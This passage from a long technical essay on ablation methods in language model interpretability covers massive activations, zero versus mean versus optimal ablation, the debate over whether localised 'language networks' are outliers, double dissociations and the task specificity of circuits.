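| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |

The infinite perplexity in the original study was probably a numerical overflow, since LLaMA-2-7B reaches about 9,000 here. Mistral-7B reaches 26 million. Its vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 33,000. The ablated model therefore gave the correct tokens far lower probabilities than uniform guessing would. Missing information alone would not make a model that much worse than guessing, so zeroing must have severely disrupted the later layers.

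Setting massive activations to zero was harmless in several models, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which ones. They noticed that the damage tended to be worse where the values rise sharply in the first few layers and then stay level. This may be because the intervention happens only once, at the layer where the values first appear. In OPT, the values build up gradually over many layers, so later layers could restore most of what it removed. If so, a harmless result would not show that the model can do without massive activations. GPT-2 fits this explanation, because its loss rose by 4.5 nats when Li overwrote three dimensions at every layer. But Li's intervention also removed the ordinary values in those dimensions at all other tokens, so the two results are not directly comparable.

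Owen and colleagues also tested the extra learned key and value vectors in a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters. The largest activation was 1,512 with the vectors and 1,416 without them, so the remedy that worked in GPT-2 failed there. The finding that has held up best is that replacing massive activations with their averages does almost no damage.

### Tracing the values to one layer

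Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, explain why the values are so constant. They found that massive activations emerge in one early layer of each model and persist because later layers only add to the residual stream. This is layer 2 in Mistral-7B, 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Qwen3-8B. The layer's MLP block is mainly responsible. When they removed the normalisation step before the MLP block, the massive activations were much smaller but still present. When they removed the block itself, large values appeared for a few layers and then faded.

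Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out what the MLP block does in LLaMA2-7B. In each affected dimension $j$, its output is roughly

$$\text{output}_j \approx \lambda_j\,(s \cdot \hat{x})^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share, and $\lambda_j$ is an exceptionally large constant. A token whose vector points along $s$ gets a massive activation in all these dimensions at once, in fixed proportions. Other tokens get almost nothing. Near the end of the network, another block adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger further, to a single coordinate of the MLP block's input.

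The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same fixed transformation to it whatever follows. This transformation moves it towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens first, 31,887 of them produced massive activations. The activation values therefore carry almost no information even about the token where they occur.

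Shi and colleagues also tested how much of this token's vector the attention blocks need. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they zeroed 10% of the entries that attention receives at the first token, in every layer after the massive activations emerge. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 86.7% to 29.1% when they zeroed the largest entries, and to 57.5% when they chose entries at random. The random control probably did so much damage because, across almost 30 layers, it hit the few massive entries in some of them. Zeroing the entries with the largest learned normalisation weights did no damage (87.5%), which suggests that these did not include the massive entries and that much of the rest of the vector is dispensable.

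### The replacement value as part of the experiment

Zeroing a component can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion (information is lost) and spoofing (the replacement value itself does harm). Comparing the damage with that from zeroing random sets of components, whether or not they are matched by layer, does not separate the two, because zero is within the usual range of values for most components but far outside it for a few.

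Whether a component is replaced with zero or with its average hardly matters when that average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed weights from language models, where the average weight is tiny compared with the weights removed. Using the average instead of zero changed the typical shift in the model's predictions by only about 2%. Massive activations average over 2,500, and for them the choice determines whether the model works at all.

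An unsuitable replacement can also make a component look less important than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced the values of all components outside it. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when those values were set to zero, but in only 3% when they were replaced with the components' values on other inputs. Some components outside the circuit normally lower the predicted word's score. Zeroing them removes that effect, so the score rises for a reason unrelated to the circuit.

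### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson define the constant that optimal ablation uses as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. The damage from optimal ablation is $g(a^*)$ minus a baseline that does not depend on $a$.

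No other input-independent replacement does less damage than the best constant, the value that minimizes $g$. Zero ablation gives $g(0)$ and mean ablation gives $g(\mu)$, and neither can be smaller than the minimum of $g$. Resample ablation draws a value at random from other inputs, so its expected result is an average of $g$ over those values, which can't be below the smallest of them. For example, if the possible draws give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 nats, the average is 0.3, and the best constant gives at most 0.1.

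No formula gives $a^*$, so researchers search for it numerically. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

The proof shows that optimal ablation can do no more damage than mean ablation, which did essentially none to massive activations. Practically all the damage from zeroing them therefore came from choosing zero as the replacement value, and establishing this takes no search for the optimal value.

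Massive activations are an extreme case, but in the GPT-2 small experiment described at the start, the replacement value also caused most of the damage from zeroing a typical component. Of the methods compared in that experiment, optimal ablation ranked components most like counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zeroing can therefore change which components appear most important, as well as how important they appear.

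The choice of replacement values also affects how good a circuit looks. Researchers had earlier identified a circuit by hand for the task of naming the recipient of an object. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside it with the mean, resample or counterfactual method, the circuit looked poor compared with smaller ones found by an automated search, which had about 84% less damage. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage than the hand-made one. Much of the hand-made circuit's apparent failure therefore came from the values that replaced the other components.

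However, optimal ablation measures only the information a component carries about the input. It would give massive activations an importance of about zero, even though the model needs them to run. The method also chooses its constant using examples of one task, so the constant can preserve anything those examples have in common.

### Where mean ablation goes wrong

Mean ablation is much simpler than optimal ablation and works almost perfectly for massive activations, but that is because they barely vary. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on half of the inputs and at 20 on the other half. Its average is 10, a value that never occurs, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Averaging vectors causes a similar problem. If a head outputs (3, 0) on half of the inputs and (0, 3) on the other half, its average output is (1.5, 1.5), which is about 30% shorter than either.

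Replacing several components with their averages makes conflicts more likely. Each average may be plausible by itself, but the model may never produce that combination, or the averages may be inconsistent with the remaining components. Resample ablation gives each component a value that occurs on some input, but it can create the same conflicts. Swapping in values from a deliberately chosen input tests what a component represents.

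The result also depends on which tokens and texts the average covers. A researcher who averaged a massive dimension over all 4,096 tokens of a long text, instead of over first tokens only, would get about 1, because one value of 2,557 adds only 0.6 to the average. Replacing the massive activation with that average would be almost the same as zeroing it. If a component carries the information that a text is in French, its average over French texts carries it too, so mean ablation on those texts would wrongly suggest that the component contributes nothing.

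Some of the results from Owen and colleagues may reflect this problem. Without the opening marker, Gemma-3-12B had a perplexity of 14.35, which rose to 14.91 when the massive activations were replaced with their averages and to 15.87 when they were replaced with zeros. In nats, mean ablation increased the loss by 38% as much as zero ablation did. The massive activations in this model may carry some information about the text. Alternatively, because they also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", a single average for all tokens after the first may be the wrong value for many of them. Optimal ablation with a separate constant for each kind of token would help to distinguish the two explanations.

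## Did ablation find a language network in language models, or a set of outliers?

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by comparing people's brain activity when they read sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. People with damage confined to the regions that respond more to sentences have trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in language models. They removed the units that responded more to sentences, found that this severely damaged the models, and concluded that language models also have units specialised for language. Critics replied that these units may just be outliers whose removal breaks a model for reasons unrelated to language.

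### The localiser and the damage

AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words from the brain studies. A unit in their study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 units. For each unit, they recorded the size of its activation at the last token and calculated Welch's t-statistic:

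$$t = \frac{m_S - m_N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_S^2}{240} + \dfrac{s_N^2}{240}}}$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_N$ are the unit's average activation sizes on sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. The units with the highest $t$ make up the model's "language network". Neuroscientists call a comparison that finds such units a localiser.

The researchers ablated up to 1% of the units in ten models with at most 13 billion parameters. As a control, they ablated three random sets of other units. The table gives average scores on GLUE and two grammar tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP. BLiMP checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

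| Model | Intact | 0.125% removed, language | 0.125% removed, random | 1% removed, language | 1% removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of all ten | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

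Removing 1% of the units lowered scores by an average of 28.5 points when they were language units and 2.4 points when they were random, an ablation gap of about 26 points. Without their language units, four of the ten models scored within four points of chance on BLiMP. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B generated "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its language units, but still produced the usual ending when random units were removed.

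AlKhamissi and colleagues had evidence besides the ablations. The selected units responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code. They also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but only when the comparison used few units. With as many as 0.5% or 1% of a model's units, the difference was not significant in either of two brain datasets. The claim that the units are necessary for language therefore depends on the ablations.

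### The outlier objection

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to how the method ablates units and how it selects them. According to them, AlKhamissi and colleagues set the units to zero, which can harm a model by producing activations that never occur in normal use. They add that some outlier neurons are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a method based on activation differences is prone to select them. Just storing such values less precisely can ruin a model. They conclude that outliers could explain the results without a language network.

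Hanna and colleagues make a related criticism of Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that zeroing a "core linguistic region" of parameters harms a model's performance in many languages. Again, zeroing could do harm unrelated to the parameters' importance. Zhang and colleagues also did not check whether the damage was selective for language, so the region might matter to the model's abilities in general.

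Hanna and colleagues base their objection on earlier research about outliers. They did not measure the size of the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected or repeat the ablation with another replacement value. Part of their argument also needs correcting, because the t-statistic does not favour units just because their activations are large. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 100 multiplies both the top and bottom of the formula by 100, so $t$ stays the same.

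Suppose an outlier averages 50.5 on sentences and 50.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary unit averages 0.505 and 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both have a $t$ of about 5.5, so the localiser ranks them equally. Zeroing the outlier changes the residual stream by about 50, of which only 0.5 distinguishes sentences from non-words. Zeroing the ordinary unit changes it by about 0.5. The localiser therefore neither favours nor excludes large units, and any it selects could cause most of the damage.

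Token frequency may also make outliers respond differently to sentences and non-words. In BERT, Puccetti and colleagues found that values in the outlier dimensions correlated with how common a token is. Sentences consist largely of common tokens, while a tokeniser splits non-words into unusual fragments. If outliers in newer models behave similarly, the localiser could select them for their sensitivity to token frequency.

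The random control would probably miss such outlier units. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B lie in two dimensions and persist through about 28 layers. A random 1% of units includes a given one of these dimensions in at least one of those layers about 25% of the time, and both about 6% of the time. The localiser is more likely than a random sample to select the same dimension in several layers, because the residual stream carries its value forward. In BERT, removing an outlier dimension from more layers did more damage.

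The results for Gemma-2B look like those of a model with a few critical units. Removing its 46 most selective units lowered its score by 24 points, more than three-quarters of the drop from removing 368. Removing random sets lowered the score by 0.8 points at 0.5% of units but 9.4 points at 1%, as would happen if one of the three larger sets had included a critical unit. But a small, specialised language network could produce the same pattern.

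### Evidence from the arithmetic localiser

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that respond more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, using the same statistic but averaging activations over all tokens. The results give some support to their reading. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the top 1% of these units lowered accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics from 37.8% to 35.7%, about the same as after removing random units (36.0%). Removing the model's top 1% of language units had lowered its performance on the language tests by 21 points.

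A localiser that usually selected critical outliers should have damaged the model in both cases. Guessing gives 25%, which limits how far the mathematics score could fall, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped only from 58.5% to 56.4% without its arithmetic units. The statistic is therefore unlikely to pick outliers in every comparison, though it may still do so when sentences are compared with non-words.

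The human language network also differs from other brain regions in which abilities survive its loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find this separation of abilities in language models. They write that removing the language units leaves a model unable to understand its input, so it fails at every task posed in words. A model would also fail at all those tasks if removing its outliers had broken it.

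### Units for grammatical agreement

A later study that shares an author with the original, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), includes a control aimed partly at outliers. The researchers applied the localiser to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to grammatical sentences compared with ungrammatical ones. Selecting units on each half of the sentences separately gave two sets that shared 63 to 95% of their units.

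For the control, the researchers took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. The two halves of this relabelled data gave sets that shared 1.03% of their units, about as many as two random sets would. If outliers always had high scores, the same ones would have appeared in both sets.

The control therefore confirms that size alone does not get a unit selected. It cannot show that outliers are insensitive to grammar, because random labels remove any real difference they could respond to. An outlier that shifts slightly when a sentence is ungrammatical would not be selected under random labels but would still be selected under the real ones.

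The overlap between phenomena is better evidence against the outlier account. Some pairs of phenomena shared almost no units, and no unit appeared in the sets for all 67. Sets for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared 15 to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6 to 8% with sets for other phenomena. Most of the selected units therefore cannot be one fixed group of outliers.

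A few shared units could still cause much of the drop in accuracy. One unit in Gemma-3-4B appeared in the sets for 52 phenomena, and that model also lost the most accuracy, 20.9 points on average. Mistral-7B lost 12.7 points, DeepSeek-7B only 0.8, and the other four models between 3.9 and 5.5. Accuracy did not fall significantly more on phenomena whose units were more consistent across the two halves of the data.

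The table gives the average loss of accuracy on sentences that the researchers had not used for selection.

| Replacement value | Share of units removed | Selected units | Random units | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Zero | 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Zero | 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Average activation | 1% | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems that most of the gap came from zeroing, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave every ablated unit the same value, a single average over all units in all layers, instead of the unit's own average. In five of the seven models, that value was within about 0.0001 of zero, so using it was practically the same as zeroing. An outlier with an average of 50 would lose almost all of its value either way.

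The gap narrowed because random ablation did more damage, not because targeted ablation did less. In the five models with near-zero averages, the damage from ablating random units should barely have changed. Average damage across all seven models rose by 4.14 points, so it would have had to rise by about 14 points in each of the other two, GPT2-XL and Gemma-3-4B. In those two models, the shared average was probably an unsuitable value for many ordinary units. This experiment is therefore little evidence for or against the outlier objection.

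### Neurons for parts of speech

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) report a larger gap for individual MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B. They looked for neurons that help the model predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. Disabling 5,228 of them, 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%.

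Their selection method, integrated gradients, made a large gap likely. Eswar and colleagues used it to rank rows in a related model without selecting for grammar, and zeroing the top rows still did far more damage than zeroing random ones.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues tried to exclude neurons that matter equally to all four parts of speech. In each layer, they listed the 100 neurons that most often ranked highly for each part of speech. The four lists contained about 207 different neurons on average, so a typical neuron appeared on two lists. A statistical test then removed neurons whose counts only reflected how common each part of speech was in the data, leaving 79% of the neurons.

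The random control matched the selected neurons by layer but not by the size of their activations or contributions. The researchers disabled all the selected neurons together, so they did not test whether removing the neurons for verbs affects verbs more than nouns. They also did not test whether removing all the selected neurons harms tasks unrelated to grammar. Their measure counts any change in part of speech, which a generally disrupted model would also produce. The 41.2% therefore shows that the neurons matter to the model's predictions, but not that they are specific to grammar.

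### Simulated aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often after a stroke. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the mistakes that 278 people with aphasia made when naming pictures. They added random noise to the weights of selected units in one layer of LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text. They then compared how often the model and each person gave each of seven kinds of response, such as a related word, an invented word or no answer.

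For 97.8% of the people, at least one noise setting matched six or more of the seven frequencies to within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues chose the affected units at random from the whole layer. When they chose only from units a localiser had selected, the match rate differed by 1.08 percentage points, well within the variation between random draws.

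This result suggests that realistic naming errors do not require damage to localised language units. It is weak evidence in the dispute, because the localiser used the picture-naming task instead of comparing sentences with non-words. The researchers also tried 4,000 settings with up to 50 random draws each and kept the best match for each person. With so many chances, either kind of damage might match almost everyone, even if one kind harmed language far more selectively. When they chose a setting and took its median result across draws, only 55.8% of people matched on six or more categories.

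### Do different grammatical tasks share components?

Hanna and colleagues looked for a shared language system without using the localiser. In five models, they found circuits for five "formal" tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, and for "functional" tasks, such as tracking which object is in which box. If models had one language network, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and little with those for functional tasks.

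They found only slightly more overlap among formal tasks. The median share of connections in common was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. But when they ran one task's circuit alone on another task, a formal circuit recovered a median of 11% of the intact model's performance on another formal task, compared with medians of 1% and 5% when the circuit and the task came from different groups. They conclude that the formal tasks may share mechanisms but that a single, unified region has yet to be found.

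These circuits could also miss the kind of network that AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for. The method scores each connection by how much its value changes between two similar inputs, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A component that responds the same way to every sentence has the same value on both, so it scores zero, whether it is a constant outlier or part of a general language network. Low overlap between circuits is therefore not strong evidence against such a network.

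### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most direct test of the outlier account would be to repeat the original ablation, but set each unit to its own average instead of zero. If the damage comes from removing large constants, it should nearly disappear, as it did when massive activations in LLaMA2-7B were set to their averages. The first token would need a separate average, as in the work of Owen and colleagues.

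However, averages taken over ordinary sentences would preserve any signal that all sentences share, so mean ablation could miss a real language network. Researchers could instead set the selected units to their average values on non-words while the model reads sentences. The outlier in the earlier example would move only from 50.5 to 50.0, so a model that depends only on its large constants should keep working. Severe damage would suggest that the model uses the difference the localiser measured, provided that moving other units by a similar amount did less harm.

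The control sets also need units similar in size to the selected ones. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares selected units with random ones and with the least active ones, but the outlier objection concerns the most active. A better control would use units from the same layers that are equally large but do not prefer sentences. If no such units exist, researchers could remove the largest units from the selected set and check whether ablating the rest still does more damage than ablating random units. In Gemma-2B, they could start by removing the 46 units that caused most of the damage.

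Finally, a model without its language units could be tested on tasks that don't require understanding sentences, such as two from Hanna and colleagues' circuit study: arithmetic written only in symbols, and repeating the last of four random tokens. If the model could still do both, general disruption would be a poor explanation for its failure on grammar. If it failed at both, the units would be serving more than language, whether or not they are outliers.

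## Does beating random show that components serve one task in particular?

A set of components is specific to a task if removing it harms that task more than it harms others. An ablation gap on one task can't show this, because removing components that the model needs for every task also does more harm than removing random ones. For example, ablating Huang's five attention heads in GPT-2 small harmed copying more than ablating any of the random sets did, but it also harmed addition.

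Testing a second task helps, but the result can still be ambiguous. Suppose removing component set A lowers accuracy by 40 points on arithmetic and 5 points on grammar. Set A may serve arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile, so that any serious disruption harms it first. Neuropsychologists rule out this second kind of explanation by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one area harms one task and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. Here, that would require a set B whose removal harms grammar and spares arithmetic, which would not happen if arithmetic were merely more fragile.

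### Double dissociations without separate modules

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a classic example of two patients with brain damage. One could read all regular words and made-up words, but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers inferred that the brain has separate modules (parts dedicated to one function) for whole words and for spelling rules.

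This inference can fail if one patient has much more damage than the other. Suppose a light lesion leaves scores of 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while a heavy lesion leaves 20% and 50%. The light lesion harms task 2 more and the heavy lesion harms task 1 more, but both tasks score higher after the light lesion. Damage to a single shared resource could produce this pattern if task 1 tolerates small losses and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. The same problem arises when a researcher compares removing a set of very large components with removing a set of ordinary ones. To rule it out, the researcher must show that removing set A harms task 1 more than removing set B does, and that removing B harms task 2 more than removing A does.

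Two other patients met this stricter standard. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. In 1995, however, David Plaut produced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words in a neural network that had no separate module for either. The network learned to turn the spellings of 40 words into meanings and then into pronunciations. It represented each meaning as a pattern of active features, with more features for concrete words. "Clean-up" units helped correct errors in that pattern.

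Damaging the connections that carried the spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words, which have many features, made better use of the clean-up connections and so depended less on the ones that carried the spelling. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but in different proportions. Plaut also found that results varied between random lesions of the same severity, and damage to either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit.

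Bullinaria considers the dispute to be largely about the word "module", since the two sets of connections do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. In simulations where Bullinaria and Nick Chater controlled for how often each item appeared in training, large networks with no specialised parts produced only single dissociations. Small networks did produce double dissociations, because individual units contributed so much to the output that each acted as a module. Language models are far larger than any of these networks, but a few outlier components can contribute more than thousands of ordinary ones, so size alone does not rule out this artefact.

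Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages such a network at random many times, some lesions will harm task 1 more and others task 2, and picking the most extreme of each gives a double dissociation. Researchers can guard against this in an ablation study by choosing the sets in advance and comparing the *difference* in damage between the tasks with the same difference for many random sets, as Huang did. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case alongside other evidence.

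### Comparing a circuit with the circuits for other tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, tests whether circuits are specific to their tasks by using other tasks' circuits as the control. The study covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, naming the recipient of an object, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones.

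To find a circuit, Li and Subramani paired each prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. They then scored every component by

$$\text{score} = (z' - z)\,g$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the component's values on the original and altered prompts, and $g$ is the slope of the correct answer's log probability as that value changes. The score estimates how much the log probability would change if the component took its value from the altered prompt. One method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. The other, relevance patching, replaces it with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.

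They took the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 examples. The circuit for the task consists of the components that made this list on at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For the control, they drew random components from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks. This is a *capacity-matched* control. They define necessity as

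$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

Necessity is the ablation gap as a share of the intact model's accuracy. If the intact model scores 90%, and it scores 60% after removing the control and 15% after removing the circuit, the necessity is (60 − 15) / 90 = 0.5.

For specificity, let $D_A(S_B)$ be the damage to task $A$ from removing the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

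$$D_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} D_A(S_B)$$

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit harms task $A$ as much as removing $A$'s own circuit. Li and Subramani ran the procedure twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. The first two columns of the table are averages over models and tasks. The last column, reuse, is the median share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

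| Components and method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than their controls on most tasks, but the damage was hardly specific to the task. The average specificity gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models ranged from −1.0 to 1.1. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons mattered from one example to the next. Mean ablation showed the same overall pattern, with specificity gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

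### Why the size of the unit changes the answer

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are not specific to one task, because circuits for different tasks share most of their components. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had on average 56% of their combined components in common. Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. Another was an attention head with attention-sink behaviour, directing about 76% of its attention from the last token to the start-of-text marker.

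If two tasks use the same MLP block, that is little evidence that they share a computation, because each block contains many neurons. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks with 8,192 neurons each. If addition used 100 neurons in every block and science questions used a different 100, the two tasks would share all 28 blocks but no neurons.

The published circuit sizes also show that these ablations were drastic. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks, and the circuits for the other five tasks include 16 to 21. A model that has lost more than half of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost any task, so ablating one task's circuit is unlikely to hurt that task much more than the others. Smaller circuits support this explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components per example, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

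These sizes also weaken the capacity-matched control. In all five models, every EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, so too few remain outside the circuit for an exact match. The necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect that the control removes fewer MLP blocks than the circuit ablation does.

Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, so they can be specific to one task. The exception is the circuits for easy and hard science questions, which have the same format. But each circuit covers only a small part of what the model does on any one example. The top 10% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B on one example is about 23,000 neurons, while the addition circuit has about 900, because the rest vary too much between examples to be included.

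In the task of naming a recipient, such a circuit can miss the features that select the name. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name depend on the example. The second ablation also removed at least four times as many features, which would increase the damage whatever those features do.

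The scoring method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and relevance patching shared 23% of their combined components. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. Anyone who claims to have found *the* circuit for addition would therefore need to explain why another reasonable method finds a different one.

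### Specificity by kind of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues, makes a stronger case for specialised components. The study divides 46 tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. It covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

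For each task, Han and colleagues scored MLP neurons much as in the previous study and selected the top 0.1% of those that supported the correct answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model. They then disrupted those neurons while the model performed each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they were not.

This comparison uses the same 46 sets of neurons on both sides. If a set did great damage only because its activations were large, it should harm tasks in every domain. The comparison therefore controls for activation size better than a random set does.

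To test the difference, they shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. Shuffling keeps the damage measurements the same and changes only which pairs of tasks count as same-domain. Overall, the real labels gave a far larger difference than shuffled ones (p < 0.0001), but the result was weaker for some domains.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Number of tasks | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains | p-value |
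|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.006 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% | 0.021 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 0.074 |

The replacement values make the small drops in other domains less informative than they seem. Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its value on an altered version of the task being tested. For addition, the altered version of 86 + 15 might be 86 + 16. A neuron that handles grammar probably has almost the same value on both, so swapping the values would barely affect addition even if addition depended heavily on that neuron.

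Zero ablation avoids this problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, the only model tested this way, zeroing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 8.5% on other language tasks and 0.7% in other domains. Zeroing the neurons for one physical reasoning task lowered accuracy by 3.7% on other physical reasoning tasks and 0.6% in other domains. The neurons are therefore selective even without misleading replacement values. The study of a "language network" did not establish this kind of selectivity.

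Tasks in the same domain may share content or wording as well as a kind of reasoning. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, some of them the same problems in digits and in words, and seven of the physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether similar wording could explain the groups. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, while grouping them by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

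They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons formed separate groups for language and reasoning, but not for the three kinds of reasoning, so the groups do not come from the prompts alone. Neither check fully rules out that neurons specialise by type of answer. The scores come from the last token before the answer, where some neurons may, for example, promote numbers regardless of the reasoning that produced them.

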